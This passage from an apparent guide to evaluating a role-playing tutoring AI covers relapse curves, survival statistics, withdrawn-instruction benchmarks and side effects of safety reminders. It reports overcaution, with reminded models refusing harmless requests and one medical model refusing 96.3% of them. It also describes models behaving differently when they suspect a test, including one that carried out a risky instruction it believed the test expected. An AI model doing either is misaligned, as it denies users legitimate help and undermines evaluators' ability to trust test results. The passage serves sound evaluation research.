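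### Relapse curves

An average score of 1.9 at turn 10 could mean that every conversation got a little worse, or that some relapsed completely while others stayed recovered. A relapse curve distinguishes these cases by showing the share of recovered conversations that have not yet relapsed at each turn. Researchers must define relapse in advance, for example as correcting fewer than two of the three mistakes.

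Some conversations will end before they relapse. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, handles this by counting each conversation only for as long as it lasted. The usual estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all turns i up to t

where nᵢ is the number of conversations still running without a relapse just before turn i, and dᵢ is the number that relapse at that turn.

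Suppose 60 conversations recover, and the school groups the turns in fives to simplify the arithmetic. By turn 5, six have relapsed, so 90% of the recoveries have lasted. Fourteen students then log off, leaving 40 conversations. Eight of these relapse by turn 10, so 80% of them last. The estimated share of recoveries that last through turn 10 is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the 14 unfinished conversations as lasting recoveries would give 77%, and dropping them would give 70%.

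This works only if the unfinished conversations would have relapsed at the same rate as the others. The students in Sorokoletova and colleagues' study tended to leave after a successful attack, and Gemma 3 tended to end its own conversations when its frustration was high, so the condition isn't met in either case. The simplest solution is to run every test conversation for the full 20 turns.

Researchers have used these curves to study how long models go before their first failure. *SaFeR-Steer* applied the Kaplan–Meier formula to ten-turn dialogues. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The agent took the small reward in 17.6% of the 84,540 runs. In about a third of those cases it did so at the first step, which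 the overall percentage doesn't show.

The clean arm needs a curve too, because an undisturbed model also gives some bad answers. If Inès fails 2% of tests in a clean conversation and the school tests her at every turn, about a third of the clean conversations will contain a "relapse" by turn 20. The school should also report how many conversations are in role at each turn, since a model that relapses can return to its role.

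If none of the 60 conversations relapses, the true relapse rate could still be about 5%. At a 5% rate, the chance of seeing no relapses in 60 independent conversations is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which is just under the 5% cutoff for ruling a rate out with 95% confidence. The exact upper limit is about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations approximates this limit, so showing that fewer than 1% relapse would take about 300 conversations with no relapses.

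### A benchmark for withdrawn instructions

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, August 2026) presents a benchmark that measures "relapse" in nearly the opposite sense. Zhu gave models programming tasks with several extra requirements, then withdrew one. A relapse meant that the final program still followed the withdrawn requirement. Qwen3 8B relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two extra requirements and 40.3% with eight.

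Zhu compared several repairs on this model, including a placebo.

| Repair | Programs that still followed the withdrawn requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| Note that the requirement no longer applies | 8.7% |
| Note with a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| Conversation replaced by a list of current requirements | 0 of 378 |

Like Shnaidman's results, these show that a note helps somewhat and rewriting the context helps most. They also support Anthropic's advice to tell a model what should happen now. But each conversation produced only one program, so Zhu's test can't show whether a repaired model would go back to the withdrawn requirement later.

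A larger Qwen model had no relapses in 600 runs, from which Zhu reports an upper limit of 0.5% on the relapse rate. That limit assumes the runs were independent, but they came from only 67 programming tasks. If runs on the same task always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 4.5%.

The other 2026 benchmarks covered here also do not measure whether a restored role lasts. Tang and colleagues ended each conversation at the first failure, and Zheng and colleagues followed models as they became more helpful but did not test whether the models became overcautious again.

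### Over-correction

A reminder can restore the behaviour a test measures but make the model worse in other ways. A model reminded to act as a tutor may start correcting too much, so some test messages should contain no mistakes. Similarly, tests of a safety reminder should include harmless requests, to check that the model still answers them.

In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised a model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the measures Gupta and Tanwisuth used, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.5, while c fell from 0.4 to about zero. The model became slightly better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, but mainly it became more likely to refuse both.

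The side effects of a reminder can vary greatly from one model to another. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, added Xie and colleagues' self-reminder to 17 models that often obeyed harmful instructions in a simulated hospital room. Harmful responses fell from 90.1% to 84.6% on average. Refusals of harmless instructions did not change significantly across the 17 models, but in one small medical model they rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made it useless as an attendant.

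A self-reminder can make a model accept more unsafe requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested one on five open models with plainly worded unsafe requests. With the reminder, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 3.0% of them instead of 7.5%, but three of the other models accepted slightly more than before. Operators should therefore test a reminder on the model they plan to use.

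The school should also check whether excessive caution wears off. In Zheng and colleagues' conversations, users who explained their purpose eventually got 37 to 75% of the harmless information they needed, depending on the model, while users who only objected or rephrased the request got 15 to 50%. If a reminded model refuses a harmless request, the school should explain the purpose of the request before concluding that the model will keep refusing.

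To measure how much information the model loses when context is removed, the school could ask it about something from the deleted part of the lesson, such as the student's exam on Friday. Zhu's list of current requirements kept the information that mattered, but it raised the share of programs in an unusable format from 0.2% to 6.0% and lowered average scores by 3.4 percentage points.

### Tests that the model recognises

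A model may behave better during a test because it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether this changes their behaviour is less certain. In *SayDo* (2026), where models controlled simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Suspecting a test may not have caused this difference, because some episodes may have looked both more dangerous and more artificial. In one case, the model suspected a test, decided that it was probably expected to carry out the risky instruction, and did so.

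If every arm looks equally like a test to the model, much of the effect cancels out of the comparison. It is harder to correct for a reminder that itself looks like part of a test. A sudden message telling Inès who she is might make the model more wary, and its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how the reminder works in ordinary lessons. The placebo should therefore look just as out of place as the reminder, and the test questions should read like a student's next message. The school could also have reviewers compare answers from real lessons, with and without the reminder, but not tell them which are which.
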